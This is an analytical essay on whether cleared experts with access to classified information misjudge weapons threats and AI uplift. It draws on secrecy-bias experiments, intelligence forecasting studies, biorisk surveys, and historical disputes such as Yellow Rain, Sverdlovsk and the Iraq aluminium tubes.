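Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports mean quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, on a scale from 1 to 11. The difference of 0.53 is small, about 5% of the scale's range. It was statistically significant at the 5% level but not the 1% level.

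In the third experiment, participants all judged the same National Security Council document, which the researchers presented as either secret or public. People again rated it more highly when they thought it was secret. They also thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions were based on secret information. A reader commenting on Richey's article reports a correlation of 0.41 (p = 0.003) between ratings of the information and ratings of the decision. If the researchers used the standard two-sided test, these figures imply a sample of about 50 people.

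The finding about decisions could matter when a committee listens to a cleared adviser. Members who cannot see the evidence may trust the adviser's recommendation more because it rests on secrets, even if the adviser gives those secrets no special weight. They would then be more likely to accept a mistaken warning or a mistaken reassurance about an AI model.

### Whether trust in secrets is a mistake

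Preferring secret information is not always an error. Travers and colleagues suggest that people learn to prefer it partly because it is sometimes better. They add that people know from their own lives that secrets can be worth having, and that governments act as though secret information is valuable. Pfaff and Miller, writing for the National Intelligence University (2021), note that American leaders treated secrecy as the basis of successful intelligence well before Congress created the modern intelligence agencies in 1947.

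A commenter on Richey's article objected to calling the preference a bias. The commenter signed as Dick Heuer, the name of a former CIA officer who wrote a standard book on analysts' errors, and asked for evidence that a classified report on an event is less likely to be accurate than a newspaper's account of it. Without such evidence, the commenter argued, trusting the classified report more is not a bias. Another commenter replied that the participants had judged the same information differently depending only on what they were told about it.

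The experiments show convincingly that a secrecy label changes how people judge a document, because they assigned the label at random. They cannot show whether that change is too large in the real world, because that depends on which documents officials choose to label. Suppose half of all reports are accurate, and officials mark 80% of the accurate reports and 20% of the inaccurate ones secret. A secret report then has an 80% chance of being accurate, and a reader is right to trust it more than an unmarked one. If officials instead mark 60% of the inaccurate reports secret, the chance falls to 57%. A reader who learned to trust the label under the first practice would trust it too much under the second.

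Overclassification may therefore turn a sensible rule of thumb into a source of error, and fraud can do the same. An article on the CIA's website describes how Chinese agents swindled the office of James Lilley, an American case officer, with supposedly inside information that was really embellished stories from provincial newspapers. In the 1950s, European con men reportedly sold articles from the Soviet press to the CIA and a West German intelligence service as reports from behind the Iron Curtain. The buyers were professionals, but we know about these cases because someone discovered the fraud, so they do not show how often professionals make this mistake.

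### Professional analysts

Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, gave intelligence analysts descriptions of reports and asked how likely the information was to be accurate. Each description included a classification level and ratings of the source's reliability and the information's credibility, on scales that NATO countries use. The researchers expected the classification level to make no difference, because officials assign it according to the damage that disclosure would do. They found no significant effect of classification in either of their two experiments.

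The two ratings affected the analysts' answers. When the ratings conflicted, for instance because a reliable source had supplied improbable information, analysts were less likely to give the same answer when they saw the same description again. This inconsistency adds random variation to their judgements rather than pushing them in one direction.

The classification result is some evidence that cleared experts resist the secrecy heuristic, but the groups of analysts were small, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect. The analysts also had better clues than participants in the earlier experiments, because they had ratings of source reliability and so had little need to guess from a secrecy label. An expert assessing AI uplift may not have such ratings for an old weapons file and might rely on the label instead. The analysts were also judging accuracy rather than danger, and an expert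 could know that a secret fact is no more likely to be true than a public one but still assume that it is more dangerous.

### When a secret label raises an estimate of danger

The second experiment by Travers and colleagues shows why the secrecy heuristic has no fixed direction. People thought more highly of a paper when it was labelled secret, whether it argued for or against intervention. Extra trust in secret evidence raises an estimate of uplift only if that evidence is more alarming than the public evidence.

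The table below shows the effect in an invented example. An expert has public evidence that a model's uplift is 2 points, along with equally good secret evidence. The expert should average the two, but gives the secret evidence 60% of the weight because it is labelled secret.

| Uplift suggested by the secret evidence | Equal weights | 60% weight on secret evidence | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
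| 6 points | 4.0 points | 4.4 points | 0.4 higher |
| 2 points | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | none |
| 0 points | 1.0 point | 0.8 points | 0.2 lower |

The first row could describe an expert who has seen a classified test in which a model solved a hard problem. The last could describe one who has read about a weapons programme that failed for reasons a model cannot fix. Both trust secret evidence too much, but the first overestimates uplift and the second underestimates it. The heuristic would raise cleared experts' average estimate if they mostly read about threats, and lower it if they mostly read about failures.

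Classification rules may skew secret evidence towards alarming findings, because disclosing a method that works would more clearly damage national security than disclosing one that does not. However, records of failures can also help an enemy by showing what to avoid, and governments may keep them secret to hide an old programme. The label experiments cannot show which of these reasons has more effect, because the researchers chose what the documents contained.

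They also did not test whether people assume that outsiders cannot find a fact because it is marked secret, the error that would most directly inflate a cleared expert's estimate of uplift. The participants judged how good the information was, and the analysts judged how likely it was to be accurate, but none of them estimated how easily someone else could find it.

Researchers could test whether marking a fact as secret changes specialists' estimates of how easy it is to find. They would take a set of harmless, publicly available technical facts, mark a random half of them as secret, and ask cleared specialists how likely an amateur would be to find each one in a day. Amateurs would then search for the same facts without seeing the marks. If the specialists gave lower probabilities for the marked facts, the mark would have caused the difference. The amateurs' success rate would show whether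 the specialists' baseline estimates were too low or too high.

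## Forecasts and surveys of people with and without access

Researchers have scored forecasts of the same world events made by people with and without access to classified information. The questions were about geopolitics rather than weapons-making, but the forecasts could be checked against what happened. Surveys have asked specialists directly about AI and biological weapons, but there is usually no outcome to check their answers against.

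### The claim that outsiders beat analysts by 30%

In the early 2010s the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, paid five teams to compete at forecasting geopolitical events. The most accurate team, the Good Judgment Project, collected forecasts from thousands of volunteers and named the best 2% each year "superforecasters".

The intelligence agencies had their own prediction market on a classified network. Participants in a prediction market buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability. The analysts traded with points instead of money.

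Seth Goldstein, who managed the research programme, and colleagues compared the analysts' market with the volunteers on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. They used a version of the Brier score, which squares the gap between each forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The market scored about 0.23 and the project's best method about 0.15. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the forecasting company Good Judgment, put the difference at 34.7%.

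David Ignatius of the Washington Post had already made a bolder claim in November 2013. Citing a participant in the project, he wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data". Fewer than a fifth of Goldstein's questions had closed by then, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wonder whether Ignatius had seen results from the year before.

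A 2017 research article then credited the 30% advantage to superforecasters and cited Goldstein's study as evidence. That study drew on the whole pool of thousands of volunteers, only a few dozen of whom were superforecasters, and it had no separate group for them.

### How much of the gap came from the method

At least part of the volunteers' advantage came from the way the project combined their forecasts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reports that the volunteers also had a prediction market that did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

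The winning method was a formula that combined recent forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and certain psychological traits, and then pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. Suppose several forecasters each put an event at 70%, but for different reasons. Someone who knew all their reasons would be more confident than any one of them, so the formula moves the group's figure further from 50%. If it squares the odds, for example, 70% becomes about 84%. Although nobody has learned anything new, the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens and rises from 0.49 to 0.71 if it doesn't.

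Goldstein and colleagues chose this formula after seeing the results of about twenty methods, which favours the volunteers. They replied that several other methods came within 2% of it.

Another experiment, reported in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019), compared two forecasting methods using the same people with the same knowledge. Forecasters had to state a probability each time they placed a trade. When researchers combined these probabilities using formulas they had tested before, the results were at least as accurate as the market's prices.

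The fairest of Goldstein's comparisons is therefore between the two markets, which nearly tied. If secret information had greatly improved or damaged the analysts' judgement, their market should have done clearly better or worse, unless something else offset the effect. One possible offset is that a classified market excludes most potential traders, and markets with few traders produce less accurate prices. The volunteers may also have been more skilled or more committed, in which case the near tie could conceal a real benefit from secret information.

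A commenter on the review, who had co-written a paper on forecasting for governments, also noted that analysts chose which questions to answer and that some may have treated the market as a break from their usual work. A specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The tie therefore shows little about how a weapons designer would do on a question about weapons design. The comparison also left out secret questions, because volunteers without clearances had to be able to answer the same questions as the analysts.

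Even a clean comparison of Brier scores would not show whether the two groups err in opposite directions, because squaring an error removes its sign. A forecaster who underestimates by giving 30% to an event that happens gets the same score as one who overestimates by giving 70% to an event that doesn't.

### Which way intelligence analysts err

One published study gives enough detail to work out the direction of the errors. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 sensitive intelligence reports and posed them as questions on the agencies' internal prediction market. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and stated the probability that each report implied. Those probabilities differed from the outcome by 0.416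 on average, compared with 0.302 for the market's.

Stastny and Lehner also sorted the forecasts into bands and counted how many of the events in each band happened.

| Middle of the band | Forecasts from reports | Share that happened | Forecasts from the market | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 30% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 50% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 70% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
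| 90% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

These figures imply that about 18 of the 99 events (18%) happened. If every forecast sat at the middle of its band, the average forecast was about 43% in the reports and about 35% in the market. The reports' analysts, who had access to secrets, therefore overestimated how often the events would happen by roughly 25 percentage points, and the market overestimated it by roughly 17.

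This is the best evidence in the forecasting literature that cleared experts overestimate, but it has no uncleared group. People without access might have overestimated the same events by as much or more. The questions also came from passages about developments that an analyst thought worth mentioning, and most such developments never happen. The questions were not all about threats, since the reports covered many topics in more than 30 regions.

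Other studies suggest that errors this large are unusual. Stastny and Lehner compared their results with earlier work using an index that is zero when events happen exactly as often as forecast. The reports in their study scored 0.097 and the market scored 0.047. Unclassified intelligence reports in an earlier study scored 0.018, and two studies by Canadian researchers found scores of 0.014 and 0.016. The studies used different questions, and Stastny and Lehner thought theirs were unusually hard, so the comparison doesn't show that secrecy makes forecasts worse.

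An error of this kind does not necessarily distort estimates of uplift. Adding 25 points to every probability would leave the uplift unchanged, but multiplying every probability by 2.4, the ratio of 43% to 18%, would also multiply the uplift by 2.4. Neither pattern fits the bands well. In the lowest band, where most estimates about mass-casualty weapons belong, the reports underestimated how often events happened.

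Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputed what the study had measured. The five analysts had given their own forecast before reading each report, and Mandel found that these forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they then attributed to the reports. Some correlation is inevitable because both figures concern the same event, but the analysts who forecast best also attributed the most accurate forecasts to the reports. Mandel concluded that Stastny and Lehner had in effect compared the market with five individual analysts rather than with the reports.

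This casts more doubt on the verdict on the reports than on the finding about the direction of error. Mandel's reanalysis found that the five analysts' own forecasts also overpredicted events, a tendency other researchers have linked to giving too little weight to how rarely such events happen. The reports, the market and the readers all erred in the same direction, and everyone involved had access to classified information.

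### What reading a secret report changed

The five analysts also gave a second forecast of their own after reading each report. Comparing their two forecasts comes close to the test needed to resolve the dispute, because it shows the same person's judgement before and after reading the report.

The analysts usually revised their forecasts towards the report they had just read. Stastny and Lehner could compare 190 revisions with a report's implied forecast, and 153 of them moved towards it. Overall, 113 forecasts became more accurate and 91 less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Mandel's reanalysis used squared errors and shows a larger improvement, with the error falling from 0.194 before reading to 0.150 afterwards.

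In the other 37 revisions, the analyst moved away from the report's forecast, and 32 of those changes were improvements. One analyst began at 60%, took the report to imply 75%, and dropped to 25%. The analysts evidently found useful facts in the reports even when they rejected the conclusions. An expert who reads a classified assessment of an AI model may do best by judging its evidence separately from its conclusion, although 37 cases is a small sample.

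All five readers already had clearances and knew a good deal before the test, so it measured the effect of one more secret document on an analyst. That effect is probably smaller than the effect of a first look at a weapons file on a university biologist.

### Forecasts of threats

Many scored threat forecasts from people whose access was recorded would be better evidence of whether the two groups err in opposite directions. Governments could produce this evidence, but US intelligence agencies do not systematically check the accuracy of their estimates, as Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. Canada has done more, and a long-term study there led to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021).

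Mandel cites earlier research which found that intelligence forecasts were more underconfident, meaning their probabilities were too close to 50%, when they mattered more to policy. Mandel suggests that pressure on analysts to account for their work may explain this. Hedging towards 50% can raise or lower estimates for ordinary events, but it leads to an overestimate for an event with a true probability of 1%. Fear of blame could therefore inflate estimates of rare attacks even among analysts who have no wish to raise an alarm.

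A few public forecasts of weapons attacks have included a date. In December 2008, a US commission on weapons of mass destruction and terrorism reported that terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The forecast had a condition, which *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes as "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* (D'Agostino and Martin, 2009) repeats the forecast without this condition.

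The date passed without a mass-casualty terrorist attack using such a weapon. This is only weak evidence against the forecast, because an event with a 55% chance fails to happen 45% of the time, and the commission's defenders can say that governments did act. A forecast that applies only if governments fail to act is hard to prove wrong, which is one reason public warnings are poor evidence for measuring bias.

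### Surveys on biological weapons

Surveys can reach the specialists whose judgement is in dispute, but they have grouped respondents by profession or employer rather than by clearance. In 2015 Boddie and colleagues questioned 59 experts in two rounds about the threat from biological weapons. Biologists often rated the use of such weapons as less likely than the other experts did.

The biologists' lower estimates would fit the claim that access raises estimates if the biologists had worked mainly from open literature and the others had read intelligence. They fit Vogel's account of tacit knowledge equally well, because people who run experiments know how often experiments fail. The odds of use also depend on how many people want to attack, and biologists have no special insight into that.

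Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that experts on biological risk generally gave higher probabilities of catastrophe and extinction than superforecasters did. The two groups nearly agreed on natural pathogens, where the experts' median probability of a catastrophe was 0.85% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Only 14 of these experts completed the first survey, and the organisers had recruited some of them because they studied catastrophic risks. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to work on preventing one, so the experts may already have been more worried before they entered the field.

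Neither comparison divided people by access to secrets, yet both found gaps like the one that the dispute attributes to secrecy.

### The 2026 survey of national security practitioners

The largest recent survey of people likely to have had access comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) invited 350 people and received 111 completed responses between April and July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government, for a median of ten years.

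Only 25 people, mostly specialists in such weapons, answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons. A third said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop a biological weapon, and another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years. The institute reports these two groups together as 70%. Twelve percent thought AI was unlikely ever to have that effect.

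The percentages suggest that the 70% represents about 17 of 24 people. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 85%, and this sample was not random. The researchers recruited through their professional networks and participants' suggestions, and they acknowledge that people who see AI as an important policy issue may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey and was a partner in the project. It has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Most of these factors would tend to raise the share who were worried, though none of them shows that the respondents were wrong.

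The answer also doesn't indicate the size of the effect. Someone who thinks AI has raised the risk by a tenth and someone who thinks it has raised it tenfold could both call the increase meaningful. In written comments, the specialists disagreed about what matters most for uplift. They broadly accepted that AI can help design pathogens, but many insisted that growing, storing and spreading them remains the hard part. One called designing pathogens "not nearly as important" as those practical abilities. The specialists also disagreed about whether small groups or state programmes are the main danger.

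Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list survey questions about respondents' expertise, government service, agencies and familiarity with AI, but none about security clearances. Many respondents must have held one, since 21% of those with government experience had worked in the intelligence community and 13% in the Department of Energy or its laboratories. But the 87% with government experience could also include diplomats who had never seen a file on biological weapons. The survey therefore cannot show how access to classified information affects respondents' views.

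Secrets about weapons design probably matter most for nuclear questions, but the published results of the survey's nuclear section include no estimate of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The 42 people who answered that section gave their views on AI in command and control, deterrence and arms control.

Respondents were asked about gaps in the national security community's understanding of AI, and most often said that the community underestimates the pace of progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. If they are right, cleared experts may be judging models that are several generations old, and so underestimating the uplift from current ones. But the question invited criticism, and 93% of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they were partly describing colleagues who knew less about AI than they did. Some saw errors in both directions.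 One said that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to integrate into military equipment.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for numerical estimates of the risk and for dates that could later be checked. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tank researchers. Of the 46, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute's summary describes the experts' degrees and fields but does not mention clearances.

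The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The institute then asked how this would change if AI reached certain capabilities. The median rose to 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

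*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which separately models attacks by lone terrorists, gives similar figures. It estimates that the annual probability of such an attack causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and if a study found that AI also helped significantly with the other steps in an attack. Subject experts and forecasters who reviewed the work arrived at similar medians, all with high uncertainty.

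Nobody can score these risk estimates, because a year without such an epidemic is very likely whether the true risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. Agreement between the groups is also weak evidence that they are right, because they may share the same mistake. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) regarded checking such estimates against real outcomes as a key unsolved problem.

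The forecast dates could be checked against later results, and they were too late. Most experts expected models to reach the capabilities between 2030 and 2040, and most participants thought no model would match the best virology team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute also thought it likely that models had already reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long written questions about making biological threats.

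On learning this, an expert who held both median views would have had reason to raise the estimated risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, based only on new information about AI and none about pathogens or terrorists. Or the expert might decide that the test had been easier than it looked and that passing it meant less. Both responses are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how well a written test predicts success in a laboratory.

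This error concerns a question close to uplift, and the people who made it probably worked mostly from open sources. They erred in the direction that critics of uncleared experts would predict, but the critics' explanation does not fit. The experts misjudged how fast public AI models would improve, which they could not have learned from classified weapons files. Superforecasters made the same mistake, and according to the 2026 survey, people inside the national security community make it too.

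The institute then asked a new panel to predict the results of a laboratory trial. Most participants made the opposite error and overestimated how much AI would help novices, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* Experts can thus underestimate a model's knowledge and overestimate what a beginner can do with it, and these errors partly offset each other in an estimate of uplift.

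## Past disputes over weapons assessments

Officials with classified evidence have disagreed with outside scientists over weapons before, and in some of those disputes the truth later came out. Two of the best documented go back to the 1970s and involved Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long argued for a ban on biological weapons. In one, officials accused the Soviet Union of supplying a poison that turned out to be bee droppings. In the other, officials were right about a deadly accident that Meselson doubted for more than ten years.

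### Yellow Rain

After communist forces took power in Laos in 1975, they attacked the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had armed against them. Refugees who reached Thailand said that aircraft had poisoned their villages, most often with a yellow liquid that fell like rain. Khmer Rouge soldiers fighting the Vietnamese army in Cambodia also reported gas attacks. On 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence containing high levels of mycotoxins, which are poisons that moulds produce. He accused the Soviet Union of supplying them to its allies. Two reports to Congress in 1982 listed about 400 alleged attacks.

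Officials had classified evidence as well as the refugees' accounts. In *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, Tucker (2001) describes intelligence reports, some of them leaked, that the Soviet Union was shipping chemical weapons to Vietnam. Journalists wrote about satellite images of weapons depots and intercepted messages that placed Soviet officers there. Sharon Watson, a toxicologist in army medical intelligence, proposed the mycotoxin theory after noticing that the refugees' symptoms resembled those of mycotoxin poisoning. She also drew on classified intelligence about the Soviet biological weapons programme, which helped make the theory look plausible.

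Specialists outside the government thought mycotoxins would make poor weapons. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, recall that the charge was so implausible that it seemed the government must have strong evidence for it. This reaction was an example of the secrecy heuristic among people without access to the secrets. In fact, Haig had one laboratory's unconfirmed analysis of a leaf and stem from Cambodia. A declassified memorandum shows that Watson and colleagues thought it "ill-advised" to publish the finding before anyone had confirmed it. The State Department went ahead, and one of its officials wrote to Haig about "securing the maximum impact from this issue". In this case, policymakers pushed to raise an alarm while a cleared specialist urged caution.

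American laboratories had been testing the yellow spots since 1979 without identifying their main ingredient. In January 1982 a British government scientist put a sample under a microscope and saw pollen. Laboratories in several countries eventually examined at least 100 samples, all of which were mainly pollen. US officials replied that the Soviets must have added the pollen on purpose, to keep the toxins in victims' bodies, and Watson called the combination a "very clever mixture".

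Outside scientists and government specialists met in April 1983 to discuss the problem. Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, had found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots contained the same mixture, even on a single leaf (Meselson and Robinson, 2008, *The Yellow Rain Affair*). That would be strange for a weapon made in a Soviet factory. Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, suggested that the spots were bee droppings. In March 1984, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched bees, flying almost too high to see, cover an acre or more with yellow spots within minutes.

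Chinese scientists had investigated the same phenomenon after villagers in Jiangsu province feared in 1976 that yellow drops falling from the sky were poison from aircraft. The scientists traced the drops to bees and published the finding in a Chinese journal in 1977, four years before Haig's speech. The American investigators had access to secret information but did not know about this important public evidence.

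Other evidence against the charge stayed secret for years. Two American laboratories outside the government reported mycotoxins in a handful of environmental samples. Government laboratories in the United States and abroad tested more than 100 such samples from alleged attacks and found none. Britain did not publish its negative results until May 1986. Before then, American officials and journalists assumed that the secret results were alarming and claimed that Britain was holding back evidence of toxin attacks to protect its relations with Moscow.

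US government investigators also discredited much of the testimony. A joint team from the Defense and State Departments worked in Thailand from November 1983 to October 1985 and reinterviewed some of the witnesses. One man who had described seeing an attack "with his own eyes" now said that other people had told him about it. A resistance leader had seen no attacks in eight years of living on the mountain where most of those in Laos had supposedly taken place.

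Officials had said secret intelligence confirmed the dates of attacks that refugees reported. The team found that three family groups from one village could not agree on the date of an incident to within a month. A refugee from Laos said aircraft flew over her village every two or three days. If the secret intelligence consisted of records of such frequent flights, almost any date a refugee gave would have been close to a recorded flight.

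The outside scientists could identify the yellow spots without secret information, but they needed samples, which they got from the US Army and from Australian and Canadian government scientists. Meselson was also not a complete outsider. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain* (2019), he recalls that the CIA had contacted him about the refugees' reports, and that he at first thought there might be something to them.

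The fullest accounts come from Meselson and other critics of the charge. Tucker, who reviewed both sides, called the affair a persisting mystery and noted that the United States had not retracted its accusation by 2001. Some doctors in the refugee camps thought local diseases could not explain the symptoms, and some students of Hmong history still want a new investigation. Attacks with some other chemical may have happened. But about 70% of the refugees' reports described the yellow liquid, and every closely examined yellow sample matched bee droppings. The officials' toxin charge was almost certainly an overestimate.

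### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. When reports reached the West, the Soviet government said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, published declassified records that show how U.S. intelligence assessments changed. In October 1979 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had only emigrants' rumours of an accident at a weapons institute, and both thought the evidence inconclusive. Analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military site in the city. During 1980 the agencies came to believe the site had released anthrax spores into the air.

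Meselson had seen classified evidence, though he is often remembered as an outsider who was taken in by the Soviet story. Early in 1980 Julian Hoptman, the CIA's lead analyst on the outbreak, invited him to the agency's headquarters for several days. According to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence*, Meselson believes he saw everything Hoptman saw, including reports from human sources. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he describes one of those sources, a doctor who had been in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and later emigrated to Israel. The doctor had not treated the patients but thought they had inhaled the spores.

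Meselson counts as a cleared expert for the evidence available in 1980. This rests on his own recollection, and he may not have seen what the agencies collected later. Still, he and Hoptman apparently read the same files. Their working group judged an airborne release "probable", the middle of the CIA's three levels of confidence, but Meselson continued to think the Soviet explanation might be true.

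Meselson relied mainly on textbooks, which said that people who inhale anthrax fall ill within about a week. Classified reports showed that victims had kept dying for six weeks. A cloud of spores passes within a day, but people can store bad meat in a refrigerator and eat it later. Government analysts accepted the same textbook figure and explained the later deaths by supposing that people had eaten meat from animals infected by the cloud. Meselson objected that the intelligence contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax, which made him doubt the sources. He was right about the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Studies from the 1950s, later rediscovered, had shown that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, so inhalation alone could explain the later deaths.

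Meselson also came close to solving the case in 1980 using a public source. A Soviet veterinary journal had named villages where livestock had died, and he worked out that four of them lay in a straight line. He thought a highway might explain this, but the line later proved to be the path of the wind.

In April 1988 Meselson hosted Soviet health officials at public meetings in the United States, and called their account "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. The next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He later told Statecraft that he had no great belief either way, and that readers had mistaken his report of the Soviet position for his own. His statements from the time are better evidence of what he told the public.

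Two days after the first of those meetings, a senior intelligence officer, Einsel, reviewed the Soviet account in a secret memorandum, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (1988). He wrote that the Soviets wanted a version "plausible to persons without access to intelligence", but their most prominent American listener had had such access. Einsel took much of his argument from the Soviet figures. Two-thirds of the reported victims were male, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. Families who shared infected meat should have fallen ill together, so the pattern looked more like an accident that exposed people at work. Anyone at the public meeting who had heard those figures could have made the same inference.

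The question was settled after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, told President Bush in February 1992 that the outbreak came from an accident at a biological weapons site. Meselson led a team to the city that June and again in August 1993. The team's pathologist examined preserved tissue, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist married to Meselson, went door to door with a list of 68 of the dead and asked their families where each had been during the day.

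In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson and colleagues reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. The evidence Meselson published proved that the American agencies had been right about the cause.

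The agencies were less accurate about the size of the accident. The first secret reports, in October 1979, mentioned 40 to 60 deaths. In a pamphlet published in 1986, the Defense Intelligence Agency said that hundreds had reportedly died and that there may have been 1,000 or more cases. The Soviet officials who lied about the cause reported 64 deaths, much closer to the 68 names on the later list. The American figures had become less accurate as the agencies gathered more reports, although some estimates still run as high as 300.

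The two sides never agreed on how much anthrax escaped. The 1986 pamphlet gave a figure of up to 10 kilograms, while Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and a gram. If the team was right, the pamphlet's figure was at least 10,000 times too high. William Patrick, who had researched biological weapons for the US Army for more than 30 years, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the low estimate. The difference mattered because a very small release could have come from defensive research, which the treaty banning biological weapons allows. Yeltsin's admission and the accounts of former Soviet weapons scientists later settled whether the Soviet Union had violated the treaty, but not how much anthrax had escaped.

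### The scale of the Soviet programme

While American agencies were overestimating the deaths at Sverdlovsk, they were underestimating the weapons programme that caused them. According to an army document from October 1981, the government's working group on biological and chemical weapons saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still kept some anthrax for weapons, but thought it only "possible" that Sverdlovsk still had an active weapons programme.

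In reality the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. In the early 1970s it began moving weapons research into civilian institutes controlled by Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its size mainly from two defectors: Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes and fled to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who reached the United States in 1992. After the accident at Sverdlovsk, the Soviets had built a replacement plant in Kazakhstan, but the United States did not learn the plant's full extent until American officials and scientists visited in 1995.

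The Reagan administration accused the Soviets for years of running an illegal biological weapons programme, and critics called this propaganda. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the accusations understated the problem. Meselson underestimated it by more, telling Congress in 1989 that, to the best of his knowledge, no country had stockpiles of biological weapons. Officials and outsiders therefore both underestimated the programme, though the officials were closer.

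A clearance gives an expert access to one government's secrets. American analysts could read everything their own agencies had collected, but the most important facts were in Soviet files. An analyst who assumes the classified record is complete may be wrongly reassured by gaps in it.

### Iraq, 2002

The people who disagreed about Iraq's weapons all had clearances, so the dispute helps to separate the effect of access from the effects of expertise and employer. In 2001 the CIA learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Its analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The US government's centrifuge specialists, at the Department of Energy and its laboratories, thought this unlikely. The tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and had the same dimensions as tubes Iraq had used for years in an artillery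 rocket.

In a classified National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most US intelligence agencies sided with the CIA and cited the aluminium tubes as compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy dissented about the tubes, and its specialists were right, but the department wrongly agreed, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both claims.

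The public heard less about the dissent. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television in September 2002 that the tubes were only really suited to nuclear weapons programmes. The unclassified version of the estimate mentioned that some specialists disagreed, but did not say that they included the government's leading experts on centrifuges. Those experts could not publish their reasons because the details were classified.

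Some outsiders doubted the claim anyway. The Institute for Science and International Security, a private Washington research group, challenged it in September 2002 and reported that government experts were divided. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had returned to Iraq, told the UN Security Council in March 2003 that the tubes were probably for rockets and that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. But other outsiders shared the government's broader view. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research organisation, concluded in September 2002 that Iraq had probably kept some chemical and biological weapons.

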